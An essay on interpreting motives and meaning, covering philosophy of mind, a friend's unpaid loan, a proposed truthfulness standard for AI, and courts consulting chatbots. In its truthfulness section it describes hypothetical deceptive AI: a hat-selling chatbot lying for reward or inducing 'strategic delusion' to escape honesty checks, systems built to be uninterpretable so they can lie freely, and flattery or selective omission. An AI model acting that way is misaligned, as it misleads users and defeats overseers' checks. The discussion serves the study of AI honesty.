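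It also can't show which of several intelligible motives a person acted on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains Davidson's point that people often have many reasons for doing what they did, though only one may be the reason they did it. Suppose a woman gives money to a hospital while her boss is watching. She wants to help the hospital and to impress her boss, and either motive would make the gift reasonable. In Davidson's view, her reason is the one that caused her to give. An interpreter who shows that a motive would make sense of an action still has to show that the person acted on it.

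### Patterns in behaviour and states in the head

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett put prediction at the centre of his account. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and predicting what it will do. You can predict this way that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to the person's eye and the signals through their nerves.

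In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses a picture of 900 dots to explain what makes such a description true. The dots form alternating black and white bars, with some dots changed at random. You could list every dot, but it is quicker to say "bars ten dots wide, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. He thinks beliefs and intentions are real in the same way, so it is right to say that a woman intends to catch the 8:15 train if this sums up and predicts much of what she does, even if she sometimes dawdles. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote of "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions" and doubted that this order describes actual mental processes.

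More than one pattern may fit the same person. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but they sometimes bet differently on what she will do, and each wins some of these bets. Dennett thinks that if neither can use the results to improve his account, there may be no fact that makes one of them closer to the truth. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejected the comparison because Brown and Jones can disagree about what Ella will do.

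The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger form of realism, on which a belief or an intention is an inner state with a definite content, carried by a structure in the brain, and behaviour is only an imperfect sign of it. On this view, Brown or Jones could be right about Ella's intention even if no bet ever showed it. Dennett answers that orderly behaviour doesn't need an equally orderly cause inside the head. For example, birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics even though those principles are not written anywhere in the bird.

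Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that people can predict behaviour without assuming that anyone is rational. If a chess player always falls for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can predict this without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. People can also predict that tomorrow's newspaper will arrive, because the newsboy reliably does what he intends to do, even though they have never asked about his motives. Fodor and Lepore also deny that taking a stance towards something can create facts about it. Forests either have the function of protecting soil or they don't, whether or not someone tells a story about a Tree Fairy.

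The newsboy example shows that someone can predict an action accurately without knowing the motive behind it. Dennett could reply that a motive is worth attributing when it supports further predictions. A boy who delivers papers only for the wages will stop when the wages stop, while one who enjoys the walk might carry on. But if the wages never stop, we may never learn from his deliveries which motive he has. Fodor would say that there is an answer anyway. Dennett could agree if the boy would behave differently without wages, but he would see nothing further to discover if the two descriptions matched in every respect.

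### Whether the person's own word settles it

The obvious way to find out what a speaker means is to ask. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him, recording what he buys. If the record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list afterwards wouldn't correct it. His knowledge of his intention works more like the list than the record, because it guides what he does. When he says "I'm getting butter", he isn't offering a theory about himself that the detective might improve on. But Anscombe didn't think people could give themselves any intention they liked just by announcing it, since what they say has to fit what they do.

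Some philosophers, including John Searle, have used this kind of self-knowledge against Quine. If translation is indeterminate, then what each of us means by our own words should be indeterminate too, yet we seem to know that we mean rabbits and not rabbit parts. Quine could answer that "rabbits and not rabbit parts" is open to the same reinterpretation as "gavagai", but many people find that hard to believe about themselves.

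People seem to know much less about why they do things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position might have affected them, almost everyone denied it.

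Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving students a job applicant's file. Some files included details that others left out, such as the applicant's good looks or a coffee she had spilled. The students rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Except when they rated her intelligence, their answers bore little relation to the details' actual effects. Their answers closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the file.

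These experiments don't refute Anscombe. The shoppers knew they were trying to pick the best stockings. They missed one cause of their choice, the position of the stockings, which was never one of their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do. We therefore have good grounds to trust a sincere person about what they are doing and what they plan to do next, and weaker grounds to trust them about what caused their behavior. Many questions about motives involve both. Somebody who says "I'm keeping the money until payday" is stating a plan, whereas somebody who says "I only snapped at you because I was tired" is offering a theory about a cause.

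### A friend who has not repaid a loan

Suppose Tom borrowed £200 from his friend Maya in March and promised to pay it back in April. It is now June. He has repaid her late twice before, each time after a reminder, but she hasn't sent one this time. In May he bought concert tickets for them both and texted her, "Now we're square." Last week he bought a new bicycle. Maya asks another friend why Tom hasn't paid. He may have forgotten, he may be hoping she will forget, or he may think the tickets cancelled the debt.

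If the friend follows Quine, he can make claims about what Tom would say and do, such as that Tom would probably pay if Maya reminded him. If two accounts of Tom's motives fitted everything he would ever say or do, Quine's reasoning, extended from translation to motives, would imply that there is no fact about which account is right. But Maya is far from that position because she hasn't asked Tom anything. The friend would be wrong to tell her that there is no fact about why Tom hasn't paid, and should say instead that they don't know yet.

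Davidson would have the friend interpret Tom's text and beliefs together. If Maya's ticket cost about £200, "square" probably means that Tom thinks he has paid her back. If it cost £20, he was more likely talking about something else, such as a lunch she had bought him, because otherwise he would be making a strange mistake. Charity supports that inference, but it doesn't support telling Maya either that Tom means well or that he kept the money to buy the bicycle. The bicycle gave him a reason to keep the money, but the friend would need evidence that he acted on that reason.

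On Dennett's view, "he forgot" is a good answer if it predicts what Tom does better than its rivals. His earlier late payments don't help much, because a forgetful man and a man who waits until someone chases him would both pay after a reminder. The friend could look for behaviour that separates them. For example, a man who has forgotten will talk freely about money, while one who is stalling will tend to change the subject. Until such behaviour turns up, the friend can honestly say that Tom usually pays when reminded, but not that he is forgetful. If nothing Tom did or would do could separate the two descriptions, Dennett would let the friend use either.

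Fodor would insist that Tom either intended to keep the money or didn't, whether or not his behaviour ever reveals it. On this view, a friend who says "I'm about 60 percent sure he forgot" is giving the probability that Tom was in a particular state of mind. The friend would need evidence about that state of mind, though, and correctly predicting that Tom will pay after a reminder would not be enough, just as the newspaper's arrival doesn't reveal why the newsboy delivers it.

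Suppose Maya asks, and Tom says, "Sorry, I completely forgot. Work has been awful." If he is sincere, Anscombe's argument gives his word special weight on whether he was deliberately keeping the money. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give Maya less reason to trust what he says about work, which is the sort of explanation anyone might have suggested. He might also be lying, since forgetting is less embarrassing than hoping she wouldn't notice. The friend could still tell her, "He says he forgot, and that fits how he's behaved before." If the friend says only "he forgot", he is also vouching for Tom's honesty.

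## A proposed truthfulness standard for questions that evaluators cannot settle

If Maya's friend believes that Tom forgot the loan, he is being honest when he tells her so, even if he has little evidence. A rule that required only honesty would allow this claim. In 2021 Evans and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for AI systems. Outside evaluators could apply it to a statement without knowing what the system believed. They meant the rule as a starting point for laws or industry standards, and they accepted that experience might prove some of their ideas wrong.

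### Why truthfulness instead of honesty

Enforcing honesty requires some way to tell what a system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie freely could build one that nobody can interpret, so nobody could show that its statements contradict its beliefs. Training could also produce such a system by accident if evading the honesty checks earned more reward.

Reliable tools for reading a system's beliefs would not catch every falsehood. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats earns a reward for each sale and a penalty for saying anything it doesn't believe. Customers buy more hats when it falsely tells them that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light. The chatbot could collect the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the claim. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and they warn that a developer could induce the false belief on purpose. An evaluator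 who tests the hats will catch the falsehood regardless of what the chatbot believes.

Interpretive claims create the same incentive. If users reward a chatbot for taking their side, it could come to believe that the users' friends are always in the wrong. But the evaluator has no object, such as a hat, to test that belief against.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evaluators don't know everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that they penalise any statement that is unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on the subject and on how the system words the claim. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system states it much more confidently than the evidence warrants.

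The system must also have been in a position to know better. Evaluators would consider what information it could get and what AI systems of its time could understand. They would ignore why it made the statement, and so judge flattery and innocent mistakes alike. They would also ignore how capable the particular system was, since otherwise a company could escape blame by releasing a weak one. One test is to ask other systems built for similar work the same question. If almost all of them describe the hats more accurately, or admit that they don't know, the false sales pitch was negligent.

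Penalties would rise steeply for statements that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. One option is to give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and to count its falsity as

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})^a,$$

where a larger $a$ puts more weight on the worst cases. With $a = 3$, a claim with an accuracy of 0 counts as 1, while a claim with an accuracy of 0.6 counts as only 0.064. An overconfident reading of a poem would usually be a minor offence.

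### When evaluators don't know the answer

Evaluators can easily assess answers to some uncertain questions. For example, they can compare a system's prediction of the weather on a day next year with the usual weather in that place. They have no such baseline for the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment. People who have studied the evidence confidently give contradictory answers, and none of them has made an obvious mistake.

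When evaluators can't settle a question, Evans and colleagues suggest judging a statement by how confident it sounds. A system that said flatly, "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment," would be negligent. It could say that such laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it added that many people interpret the evidence differently. Evaluators would treat the opposite conclusion the same way, so they wouldn't have to decide who is right.

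A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it also said that almost every scientist disagrees. The standard allows this because an accepted view may be mistaken, and a rule enforcing it would make the mistake harder to discover. A system can also be useful without taking sides, by reporting surveys of economists or summarising their arguments, because evaluators can check whether it has done so accurately.

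### Tentative claims and probabilities

A tentative claim differs from a claim about probability. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that says it has considered all the evidence and that "God is exactly 72% likely to exist". The system expresses doubt about whether God exists but not about the 72% estimate. Listeners will infer that further evidence would hardly change the estimate, so they have little reason to look elsewhere, whereas a tentative claim encourages them to do so.

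Someone might be 50 percent sure that a fair coin will land heads and 50 percent sure that a stranger's text message is angry. Further study wouldn't change the estimate for the coin, but one more message from the stranger could change the other estimate completely. Saying "50 percent" in both cases hides this difference.

Evaluators could find a stated probability negligent for being too high or too low, but sounding less confident always lowers the risk of a penalty. The rule for tentative claims does not penalize a system for saying "perhaps" about something almost certain, although a forecaster would get a worse Brier score for such needless doubt.

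### The rule applied to a poem

Suppose a chatbot says that the ending of "A slumber did my spirit seal" is consoling. Evaluators first have to decide what it has claimed. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height and false of volume. They would score each meaning separately, then weight the scores by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way. Suppose half the chatbot's listeners think it means that Wordsworth intended consolation, which evaluators score at 0.6. The other half think it means that many readers find the ending consoling, which evaluators score at 0.9. The sentence then scores

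$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.75.$$

The chatbot could have scored 0.9 by saying that many readers find the ending consoling, so this method rewards speakers for being clear about which claim they are making.

Evaluators would struggle to justify 0.6 or any other score for what Wordsworth intended. The proposal treats a question as settled if the great majority of people who study it closely agree on the answer. By that test, it is settled that "diurnal" means daily, but not that the ending consoles. Flatly stating that the ending consoles is therefore overconfident. It is also negligent, because a chatbot could easily have known about the famous quarrel between Brooks and Bateson. "I read the ending as consoling, though many critics find it horrifying" would pass, as would a suitably tentative version of Davies's theory that "She" is the poet's own spirit.

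This is a sensible result, and evaluators can reach it without knowing what Wordsworth meant, as long as they know that informed readers disagree. But if every chatbot calls the ending consoling, comparing them won't show that any was negligent. Evans and colleagues recognised that systems with similar incentives may make the same false statements, and suggested that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

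### Being unsure when there may be no answer

The rule assumes there is a truth to be unsure about. If Krausz is right that Bateson's reading and Brooks's are both admissible, a chatbot that says "I may be wrong, but the ending seems consoling" expresses misplaced doubt, because it suggests Brooks might be right instead.

Some philosophers hold a similar view about taste. *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste* (Buekens, 2009) describes their claim that when one person calls a roller coaster fun and another says it isn't, both can be right. If interpretations worked like this, evaluators would be penalising confident speakers who had made no error.

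Evans and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they discuss vague statements such as "It will happen around 2pm". They would let an accuracy score measure how well such a statement fits the facts, rather than how likely it is to be true. Evaluators could score a reading of a poem in the same way. But a user who hears that the ending is "probably consoling" will think that one answer is likely to be correct, not that the description fits fairly well.

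A chatbot can avoid the misplaced doubt by saying, "The last two lines support both readings, and critics have defended each." This is a confident claim about the evidence, and evaluators can check it against the poem and the criticism. Hirsch would still want to know which reading is more probable.

### Caveats and follow-up questions

Under this rule, a caveat never counts against a system, so a cautious developer might attach one to every answer. Evans and colleagues compare this danger to the long terms of service that customers ignore. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems that avoid them. Users might also trust those systems more, because a claim without a caveat has to be closer to the truth to meet the standard.

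These replies work best when few answers need a caveat, but most answers about disputed interpretations would need one. A user who sees "critics disagree" beside every poem will soon stop noticing it. Users who prefer decisive answers could also push developers to make systems hedge too little. Developers would have to train systems to hedge in proportion to the evidence, and the rule gives them no reason to avoid hedging too much.

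A tentative answer can also mislead by what it omits. A chatbot might say that the poem's ending "seems consoling to me", cite "Tintern Abbey" and never mention the line "No motion has she now, no force." Each statement could meet the standard, yet the user would see only one reading. Evans and colleagues accept that a tentative tone may not protect some users from skilled deception. They suggest requiring a system to state the consensus whenever it disagrees with it, but critics have no consensus on this poem.

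Users can also question the system about its answer, a safeguard the proposal calls "truthfulness amplification". A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether a firm that audits AI systems would find the conversation misleading. A chatbot that had left out Brooks's reading would then have to admit the omission or tell a more obvious falsehood.

An auditor could easily tell whether a chatbot had omitted a famous rival reading, but would find it harder to tell whether a day's research would change someone's mind about the poem, since that may depend on whether the person read Brooks or Bateson first. Users also have to think to ask, and participants in Zhi and colleagues' poetry experiment often didn't open the other interpretations they were offered.

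Questions about the system's own motives are less useful because, without tools that reveal a system's beliefs, evaluators could check its answer to "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" only through indirect evidence. Honesty was hard to enforce for the same reason. The phrase "seems consoling to me" is also hard to check. Evaluators can hardly refute it as a report about the chatbot, and they cannot settle it as a claim about the poem.

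### What entitles someone to assert a reading

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* discusses two kinds of evidence for this rule. First, "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds contradictory, although both halves could be true. Second, people challenge a claim by asking "How do you know?", as if the speaker had implied knowing it.

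Williamson's rule is stricter than a ban on negligent falsehoods, because it also forbids well-supported claims that turn out to be false. Nobody can know something false, so if Brooks and Bateson contradict each other, at least one of them should not have stated his reading flatly. If the poem has no correct reading, neither should have. Either critic could have called his reading probable, but only if he knew that it was.

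Yang and Goldberg (2017) note in *Assertion* that many philosophers find the arguments for the knowledge rule unconvincing. Kneer and Marsili's *The truth about assertion and retraction* reviews experiments on how people judge assertions and concludes that people don't expect speakers to say only true things. That conclusion doesn't show that AI systems should have the same latitude. Evans and colleagues think AI systems could meet higher standards than people do, and at lower cost.

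The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied assertion in fields where experts disagree. He calls a disagreement between equally competent and well-informed people "systematic" when it is widespread, entrenched and extends beyond a single point. The dispute over Wordsworth's ending seems systematic in this sense, since it is connected to larger disagreements about how to read poetry.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Assertion* describes a puzzle that Goldberg finds in systematic disagreements. It seems that people should assert something only if they have good enough grounds, and that nobody in a systematic disagreement has them. Yet some assertions in these disagreements seem proper. Goldberg imagines a philosopher called Yang who doesn't seem to break any rule when speaking to a large group of colleagues, some of whom hold opposing views.

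Goldberg answers that the grounds a speaker needs depend on what the speaker and audience both understand about the occasion. Yang's colleagues know that the thesis is controversial, so they take it as a position Yang is prepared to defend. Goldberg has also suggested that philosophers can regard a view as defensible without believing it. Critics at a literature seminar can rely on the same understanding. But a student who asks a chatbot about a poem at home may not know that critics disagree, and may take the same claim as established fact.

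A chatbot therefore needs to make clear whether it is presenting a reading as known, believed or defensible. "Bateson is right" presents the reading as known. "I find Bateson more convincing" reports a belief, so it is honest only if the chatbot has that belief. A chatbot that prefers Brooks the next time someone asks may not have it. "There is a good case for Bateson's reading" presents the reading as defensible, which the user can test by asking how Bateson would explain "no motion" and "no force".

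In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) discusses theories that suit claims of this last kind. They explain assertion as taking on a commitment, such as a commitment to defend the claim if challenged, and they need not presuppose any notion of a correct assertion. A chatbot could keep such a commitment even if the poem had no single meaning, by giving its reasons and withdrawing the reading if they failed. But a fluent chatbot can defend almost anything, so it also needs to tell the user how strong the case for Brooks is.

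### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Unlike the rule for tentative claims, this ranking discourages needless hedging, but it works only for questions with a right answer.

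In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Users could explicitly override "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view". "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, a weaker default that a model could set aside if the context suggested it.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI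 admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

A model is truthful about its uncertainty if what it says matches what it believes. To check this, OpenAI needs a way to find out how uncertain the model is. Evaluators of negligent falsehoods could work without this kind of evidence.

The values and rules also leave open what a model should do with a poem that has two good readings. The model could be objective by describing both or by arguing for the one with more support. A user who asks "Is the ending consoling?" may or may not be asking it to take a side. If the model is confident that the lines support both readings, it may not be uncertain.

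OpenAI gives more guidance on interpreting what users want. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should raise considerations the user may have missed and ask for clarification where necessary, but leave the decision to the user. This works because the user is there to answer, unlike Wordsworth or a friend who has stopped replying.

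An earlier change may help in the friend's case. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks, "Why is my friend angry with me?", a model could first point out that the friend's message shows no anger.

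## Courts that ask chatbots what a word means

A court has to rule for one side even when the case depends on a word that people use in different ways, whereas a chatbot discussing a poem can leave two interpretations open. The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, faced such a dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. A child's injury on the edge led to a lawsuit, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping, so they argued over whether installing the trampoline was "landscaping".

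The trial court consulted dictionaries and decided that it wasn't. The appeals court ruled for the insurer without settling the question. On his policy application, Snell had answered "No" when asked whether his work included putting up recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

### Judge Newsom's experiment

Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". As a textualist, he thinks courts should give words their ordinary meaning unless there is a clear sign that the writer intended a special one. The dictionaries didn't give him one consistent test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude paths and garden lights, while requiring it to improve how a place looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once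 done and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why.

Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer, altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", matched his own impression. They then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping", while Bard's was that it depended on how you define the term.

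Bard's answer was more honest than ChatGPT's because it identified what the parties disagreed about. ChatGPT's "yes" was stronger than its explanation supported. People may be able to call a trampoline landscaping even if they ordinarily don't, and neither fact shows that the policy covers it.

Newsom thought chatbots might still help judges, alongside dictionaries. The models are trained on a vast range of everyday writing, between 400 and 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges can also publish their questions and the chatbot's answers, whereas they seldom explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another. He acknowledged that models may miss how people speak offline or in particular regions. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled but didn't mention that the word also means a knitted cap in the American South. He also came to regret asking about the trampoline.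 He thought a model, like a dictionary, might show how people use a word, but that applying the word to the facts was a different task.

### What the court might be looking for

Newsom thinks the meaning of "landscaping" depends on how ordinary people use the word. He later wrote that the ideal test would be to survey every living speaker of American English. An answer about ordinary meaning therefore has a ground truth, although it isn't practical to collect all of it. An honest chatbot could say, "Dictionary definitions support both readings, and I don't know of a survey about trampolines." If a survey found that 60 percent of people would call the work landscaping, the chatbot should report that split, not a 60 percent chance that the policy covers Snell.

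The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that ordinary usage often leaves a case undecided. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but may or may not apply to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment. Hart held that judges who make such choices are partly making the law. His critic Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose, and asked whether the ban would stop people from mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial.

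If Hart is right, a chatbot can say flatly that planting a hedge is landscaping and that mending a car isn't. For the trampoline, it should say that the word leaves the question open, not that the work is "probably landscaping". The chatbot could still estimate how a court would rule, because someone can check that forecast, but it should say that it is forecasting.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases almost always have a right answer, although lawyers may never agree on it or be able to prove it. He thought judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should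 profit from their own wrong.

On Dworkin's view, a chatbot can sensibly say it is 60 percent confident that Snell's policy covers the trampoline. But it needs evidence about much more than the word "landscaping", including what Snell wrote in his application and how the law treats unclear terms. The Eleventh Circuit was willing to assume that the word was ambiguous and to read it in Snell's favour, but he lost because of the application. A chatbot that answers "no" without mentioning the ambiguity could therefore leave out the fact that would help him.

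### Thirty answers about a robbery

Later in 2024, the same court had to interpret "physically restrained", a phrase that Newsom couldn't find in any reputable dictionary. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" someone. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching him. In *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) explained that earlier decisions required the court to apply this rule to Deleon, though all three judges thought those decisions had misread the phrase.

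Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of physical restraint ten times each, using a new chat each time. The wording and examples varied, but he found a "common core" in all 30 answers: physical restraint involves bodily contact or an object such as handcuffs. The variation worried him at first, since a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. He then learned that chatbots are designed to choose their words partly at random, and he came to find the variation reassuring, because people stopped in the street would also give slightly different definitions.

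*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) cites an objection to that comparison from Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who point out that repeated answers from one model resemble one person answering the same question many times. Ten similar answers from Claude show that it is consistent, but ten people might still disagree.

The common core favours Deleon, since a pointed gun doesn't touch anyone. It helps less when a robber also blocks the door, because at least one of Claude's answers counted blocking someone's path as physical restraint. Judges disagree about such cases too. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five federal appeals courts require more than pointing a gun and giving an order, while five, including her own, apply the rule more broadly.

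In 2025, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT as evidence of common knowledge in his dissent in *Ross v. United States*. The court had overturned a woman's conviction for animal cruelty because prosecutors hadn't proved that leaving her dog in a hot car for over an hour would harm it. Deahl thought everyone knew it would. ChatGPT answered that it was harmful at 98 degrees Fahrenheit with the windows slightly open, but answered "it depends" about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees. Grimmelmann and colleagues observe that this is a question about dogs, not about the meaning of a word. A vet could check ChatGPT's answer, but that wouldn't show that most people know it. Deahl accepted that ChatGPT was a poor proxy for common knowledge and treated its answers as only some evidence of it.

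### The case for generative interpretation

Newsom's experiments drew on *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that judges use language models to help interpret contracts. A dictionary gives a judge a few editors' opinions about a word in isolation, while a model can read the whole contract and other evidence of what the parties were trying to do, at very little cost. Arbel and Hoffman thought this would matter most in ordinary cases, where the parties can't afford a long dispute over meaning. They wanted models to assist judges, not replace them, and said the methods still needed refining and testing.

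One of their examples was a Florida divorce case, *Famiglio v. Famiglio*. The couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the day one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew her petition, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model called davinci-003 and asked which filing date mattered. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then choosing one. They looked at the probabilities at the point where the model named a filing. It gave "second" 94.72 percent and "first" 0.68 percent. They suggested that numbers like these could give courts a better sense of how likely each reading was, assuming the couple had meant their words in the ordinary way, but warned against taking the numbers literally.

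### Small changes that reversed the answer

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated these experiments with small changes that shouldn't affect the meaning of a contract. OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003, so they put the divorce question to its recommended replacement. The old model had favoured "second" by more than 100 to 1, but the new one favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1.

They then made the question multiple choice. Most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 picked option A, whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order, but they avoided choosing from about 50 percent to about 80 percent of the time, depending on which spouse had which name.

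The trampoline question was just as unstable. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5, its answer was that installing a trampoline was not typically landscaping. That answer depended partly on chance wording in the model's earlier definition of landscaping. If the definition's list of examples ended with "other features", a yes was three times more likely than a no. When they ran the two questions 1,000 times, Newsom's wording produced yes twice as often as no, but replacing his first question with "whats landscaping mean?" produced no six times as often as yes.

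Another of Arbel and Hoffman's examples came from insurance disputes after Hurricane Katrina, in which courts had to decide whether "flood" covered man-made disasters. Models represent text as lists of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Arbel and Hoffman measured how close the insurance clause was to various natural and man-made causes. The two kinds of cause were mixed together in the results, which suggested that the difference didn't matter much. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied the reference point for comparing the lists and the method of rescaling the results. Of the four combinations, one reproduced the original finding, one suggested the opposite, one was inconclusive, and one failed a check that Arbel and Hoffman had built in.

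All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from the results how often a current model would reverse itself. A judge could also try many wordings and several models and look for an answer that stays the same. But agreement between models can be misleading. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both picked option A, and their matching answers were not evidence about the prenuptial agreement.

### What a model's probability measures

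The 94.72 percent in the divorce case was the probability of one word at one point in a sentence. The model could have phrased that sentence differently. In the newer model, "first" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". To find how likely the model is to choose "first" overall, we need to add up the possibilities for every wording $w$:

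$$P(\text{first}) = \sum_w P(w) \times P(\text{first} \mid w).$$

Suppose that these are the only two wordings and that the model must name one of the filings. If it uses the shorter wording 80 percent of the time, the probability of "first" is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.57.$$

If the model uses each wording half the time, the probability falls to about 0.42, and "second" becomes the more likely answer. The result has changed only because the model phrases its answers differently, even though the contract is the same.

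The confidence a model states is different from the probability it assigns to its answer. Arbel and Hoffman asked ChatGPT whether most policyholders would expect an insurance policy to cover a burglary, and it wrote "90%". Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the question and found that the model gave the text "90%" a probability of about 54 percent, but neither figure came from counting policyholders. Grimmelmann and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to fill in a rating out of 100 without telling it what it was rating. About half the time it chose 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60, so some of these numbers may reflect which numbers the model tends to write.

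Testing whether a model's numbers measure ordinary usage requires comparing them with what people say. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using an earlier survey in which Kevin Tobia asked 2,800 English speakers about terms in statutes. Three of the four methods they tried gave results significantly different from the survey's. The comparison shows that a claim about usage can be tested, and that testing several methods might identify a good one for a given model.

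Even a perfect match with the survey would not show what the law requires. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the written arguments from 37 US Supreme Court cases, and it reached the same result as the Court in 27. That makes it 73 percent accurate as a predictor of the Court. But Unikowsky wrote that he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that, if so, he can't use the Court's decisions as the ground truth. Dworkin would allow that Claude might be right where the Court was wrong, but showing this would take a legal argument, not just a persuasive style. On Hart's view, the law might have permitted either result in some of the ten cases where Claude and the Court disagreed.

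### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think something could still be wrong even if a future model gave the same answer however a judge worded the question. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and contest its meaning. This is a form of interpretive closure, which turns a situation that supports several readings into one settled account. Their definition excludes terms with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "bat" in a report of a baseball game.

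Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe risks at three levels: process, output and ecosystem. In the process, people lose opportunities to think through an interpretation, and the power to decide what a word means moves from judges and the public to AI companies. In the output, the answer leaves out other readings or hides that a case is borderline. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible contains passages that might count, but a yes or no answer hides the difficulty of deciding. Across the ecosystem, many such answers can make one interpretation the default, especially when people reuse a model's labels as if they were facts. They illustrate these risks with examples but don't measure how often they occur.

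Judges also choose between meanings, often in a single word of a ruling. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating a model's choice differently. First, models are cheap and always available, so one model's habit can affect a very large number of decisions. Second, people may be more inclined to accept a model's polished answer as final than a person's, which they might argue with. Third, a judge follows a recognised procedure and gives reasons under their own name, and the losing side can appeal, but a model's answer usually lacks these safeguards.

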